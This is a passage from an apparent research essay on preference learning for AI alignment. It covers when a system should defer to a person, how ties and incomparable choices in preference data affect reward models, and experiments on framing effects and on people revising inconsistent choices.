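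Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove this more generally. They model the problem as a signalling game, in which the person has private information and sends the system a set of comparisons before it moves. The system starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, updates it on the comparisons, and makes the move with the highest expected utility for the person. If the person never errs, deferring is at least as good as the other two moves. If the person sometimes errs, a system without uncertainty never defers, while an uncertain one defers when the benefit of the person's knowledge outweighs the harm from their errors.

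They also simulated 1,000 people who each sent 30 noisy comparisons. A system that used only the most probable utility function never deferred. Three systems that kept an approximate measure of uncertainty did defer, and they made similar decisions. But a measure of uncertainty can miss what the system should ask about. An ensemble of reward models trained on picks pooled across frames can agree almost perfectly, so a system relying on it would have no reason to ask.

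If there is any penalty for sending a message, a system without uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalise messages. That seems too simple, because messages take up the user's time, and a system that ignores this will ask too often.

### What a forced choice hides

Take the writing assistant's heavy rewrite, with rewards of 10 and 2, and its light edit, with rewards of 4 and 5. Suppose now that these rewards come from two standards that the user holds at once, and that the user can't settle how much weight each deserves. If a form insists on a pick, Benavoli and colleagues assume that the user draws a weight afresh each time, so the picks can reverse. They show that the chance of picking *x* over *y* is roughly

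$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right)$$

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are *x*'s leads under the two standards, *t* is the average weight on the first standard, τ is the spread of that weight, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. The heavy rewrite's leads are 6 and −3. With an average weight of one-half and a spread of 0.16, the user picks it about 85% of the time and the light edit otherwise.

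This user makes no errors, but the formula has the same form as a model of someone who does, so a learner that assumes a single utility function will treat the reversals as noise. The apparent noise is largest where the standards conflict most, so the learner will give the user's answers the least weight on the choices where it most needs to ask.

Benavoli and colleagues call current alignment practice "flawed from the start" because it forces judges to pick between options. Their result is narrower than that, since a forced choice rules out deferring only if the system also ignores its uncertainty. Some labelling projects also let judges decline to pick.

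Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let the person select both options and to learn several utility functions. In a demonstration with 100 simulated choices, their method recovered two utility functions that explained the choices, but not the scale of either, so the common-scale problem remains. They then extend the game so that each move has one payoff per utility function, and the system compares moves by dominance. The person approves the new option only if it is better under every function. They prove that neither acting nor doing nothing dominates deferring to a person who doesn't err.

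This guarantee needs a qualification, since they note that their results hold when one option is strictly better than the other. Suppose the new option's leads over the status quo under the two functions are either (10, −1) or (−1, 10), with equal probability. The person would keep the status quo in both cases, since neither is an improvement under both functions. Acting without asking would gain 4.5 on average under each function, so it dominates deferring. The problem is treating "I can't compare these" as a vote for the status quo. It would be better to let the person add that the system may choose.

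### Four reasons for not picking

A judge may decline to pick for at least four reasons, and each should affect the admissible reward set differently. Take the earlier example in which an answer's reward is *w* times its helpfulness plus (1 − *w*) times its caution, and *w* lies between 1/4 and 3/4. A judge compares an answer scoring (2, 0) with one scoring (0, 2) and declines to pick:

| Answer | Meaning | What to do with the reward set | Range of *w* |
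|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Any small improvement would decide it | Keep only rewards that score both the same | Exactly 1/2 |
| Cannot tell | Any difference is too small for the judge to detect | Keep rewards with a small gap, here up to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Cannot compare | Each is better in some way, and the judge can't weigh them | Keep rewards on both sides | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| No opinion | The judge has no view | Change nothing | 1/4 to 3/4 |

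These rules follow from the definitions and are not published results. "Cannot tell" can also mean that the judge lacks the knowledge to check the answers. In that case the gap could be large, so developers should leave the set unchanged and find a better-informed judge.

The worst mistake is to record "cannot compare" as "equally good", because that shrinks the range for *w* to a single point when the judge's answer was a reason to keep it wide. "Cannot compare" and "no opinion" leave the same range for now, but new evidence affects them differently. Evidence that *w* is above 1/2 would supply an opinion for a judge who had none, but it would contradict a judge who found the answers incomparable.

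Existing forms often merge these answers. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a "tie" option and another labelled "both bad / cannot judge", which puts a firm verdict and the lack of one under the same label. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) uses one code for every failure to decide and still assumes that the person has an underlying utility function. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that ties are not noise and that developers should keep them separate from disagreement between annotators. But it defines a tie as indifference, so it has no category for a single annotator who is torn.

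Developers can test for indifference by slightly improving one answer and asking again. They can also let people report indifference without losing money. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) does this by letting people select several options from a menu. Someone who selects all of them gets one at random and pays nothing, so an indifferent person has no reason to hide their indifference. Someone who selects only some and later switches to an option they left out loses money.

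### What ties do to a trained model

Ties are common. Kaufmann and colleagues report that 26% of the annotations in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, are ties. They exclude these from training and testing. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, the median tie rate is 21% for closely matched models. Discarding ties therefore removes mostly close comparisons, as an agreement filter does.

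*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) instead uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that gives ties a probability of their own. In a standard version,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

with the same formula for B, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If θ is 2 and the true gap is 1, A wins 57.6% of the time, B wins 15.5%, and 26.9% are ties. Discarding the ties gives a gap of 1.31. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* does, gives 0.90. Half-votes also make four ties look the same as two votes for A and two for B.

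The extended model recovers the true gap only if judges declare ties because the gap is small. If some judges use a tie to mean "cannot compare", the model will pull the rewards of very different answers closer together.

Experiments suggest that including ties can help, or at least does little harm. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding tied pairs to a modified form of DPO kept the trained model closer to its starting point. However, *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) reports that in simulations with ties between options of nearly equal value, one measure of ranking quality fell from 0.418 to 0.335 for one learning method and from 0.354 to 0.285 for another. The drop came from the information lost to ties.

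Developers can also create ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) takes a winning answer, makes a second version that differs only in features that shouldn't matter, and labels one of the two the winner at random. On average, the training loss for such a pair is lowest when both versions get the same reward, so the model learns to ignore those features. This could reduce a preference for padding that appears under every framing, if developers know which features are irrelevant.

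AI judges may misuse a tie option. When *GenArena* (2026) offered one to an AI judge of generated images, the judge stayed neutral in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner. Counting neutral answers as wrong, its accuracy on those cases was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% when it had to choose. But when it had the tie option and still chose a winner, it was right about 90% of the time, so its neutral answers did mark harder cases. It may be better to show AI judges the options in both orders and make them pick a winner each time, since developers can then see where the picks conflict.

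None of this work both offers human judges all four answers and compares models trained with and without the distinctions, so the effect of the distinctions on a trained model is unknown.

### What a question is worth

Now suppose that only one of the two frames should count, and the user can say which. If the assistant weights the frames equally and doesn't ask, its best choice is the heavy rewrite, which has an average reward of 6. If it asks, it can give the heavy rewrite under frame 1, for a reward of 10, or the light edit under frame 2, for a reward of 5. The average is then 7.5, so asking can add up to 1.5 to the average reward, and the assistant should ask if the interruption reduces the reward by less than that.

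If frame 1 has probability *p* of being the one that counts, the question is worth

$$\min\{6p,\; 3(1-p)\}$$

This peaks at 2 when *p* is one-third, where the two edits are equally good on average. A question is therefore never worth asking if asking it lowers the payoff by more than 2. The peak also equals the smallest worst-case expected regret that the assistant can achieve by choosing at random.

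Asking is worth more to a system that would otherwise do nothing. Suppose the choice is between the heavy rewrite and leaving the draft alone, and leaving it alone has a reward of 3 under both frames. An assistant that acts only on dominance leaves the draft alone and gets 3. If it asks, it gets 10 or 3, an average of 6.5, so asking adds 3.5 on average.

The answer also has to be reliable. If it identifies the right frame with probability *q*, following it in the original example gains 4.5*q* − 3 points. The gain is 0.6 if the answer is right 80% of the time and zero if it is right two-thirds of the time. If the same frame should count for 1,000 of the user's drafts, one reliable answer gains 1,500 points. Assistants should therefore prefer questions about lasting priorities to questions about a single draft.

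These values depend on a common scale. Multiplying the frame 1 rewards by 0.1 cuts the value of the original question from 1.5 to 0.3. The penalty for interrupting the person has to be on that scale too.

### Every question has a frame

The calculation assumes that the answer reveals which frame should count, but the question's own wording and format can change the answer. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reanalyses data from people who both chose between gambles and put a value on them. In 80% of the comparisons, people looked more averse to risk when choosing than when valuing. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment on two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. Of the people who chose directly, 48% preferred one programme, but only 12% of the answers favoured it when other people stated what would make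 the two equally good.

If the user's answer only reflects how the assistant asked, it will identify the right frame half the time, which is no better than guessing. No way of asking avoids this problem completely, but three approaches reduce it.

Developers can ask the question in several framings. If the user names the same priority each time, the answer has passed the same test as any other comparison that holds across framings. Otherwise, the system has used up the user's time and still has no ranking.

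A system can ask the user which frame, or which general rule, they endorse. One answer could settle many decisions, but people's endorsements are a poor guide to their choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) offered people rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, that would make decisions for them. About 85% of participants accepted a typical rule, but they broke it about as often as those who declined it.

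Developers can also show people their conflicting answers side by side and let them revise. This gives people information they didn't have when they made each choice, which is a reason to give the revised answer more weight.

### Whether people revise, and whether it lasts

The most relevant evidence comes from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), in which 596 students made hypothetical retirement investments, with the same choices presented in seven frames. When a student's choices conflicted, the researchers showed both and asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ. Students could change either choice, both or neither. As a placebo, they also showed students pairs of choices that already agreed.

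Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 46% of conflicts ended in a consistent revision, while students changed their answers in only 1.9% of the placebo cases. The placebo result shows that people don't change an answer merely because someone asks about it, but the placebo pairs contained no inconsistency, so they can't be used to test whether students felt pressure to look consistent.

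The improvement only partly lasted. The students' choices formed an average of 1.1 cycles at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, but 0.8 at the start of the second. Conflicts between frames also partly returned, though students began the second session with fewer than they began the first. Most students saw different sums of money in the second session, so these figures show old habits returning in new choices rather than students reversing particular revisions. By the end of the second session, the share of possible conflicts between frames that occurred had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%.

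One kind of conflict did not become less common. Some students chose differently after turning down a safe investment than when they had never had that option, and they were about as likely to do so at the end (14.2%) as at the beginning (13.9%). An agreement filter would treat this history as a frame, but some people may think this history matters to the choice.

The students' reasons fit the distinctions between ways of not picking. When they left a conflict in place, they explained it 57% of the time by saying that the situations really differed, and 25% of the time by saying that some options were equally good. When they revised, 46% of their explanations were that the first choice was a mistake, but 38% were that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. In that 38%, the procedure may have created a preference instead of uncovering one.

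Results from other experiments differ on how often people regard their inconsistencies as mistakes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who broke a rule they had accepted were more likely to change their choices than to give up the rule, but more than a third of violations remained. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed that experiment, repeated part of it with 451 people, and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people could decline to choose and became more consistent with practice, but a third still broke one basic rule of consistency in their last 15 decisions.

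In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's presentation had favoured the rules. They removed the deliberately absurd rules that had appeared beside the sensible ones, used more neutral language, and let people review all the choices related to a rule together. They also used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, the gamble with the better overall odds pays nothing in a case where the other pays €30, so someone who fears regret might refuse it. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

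The two experiments differ in several ways, so the change in presentation may not explain the whole contrast. Still, anyone who plans to settle conflicts by confronting people with them should be careful, because the confrontation is another frame that can affect the answer. A labelling project could randomly vary the wording of the confrontation and accept a revision only if judges settle on the same answer under each version. It should also test the judges on new pairs a few weeks later. Judges who want to keep both picks should be able to, and the system should then leave the two answers unranked.
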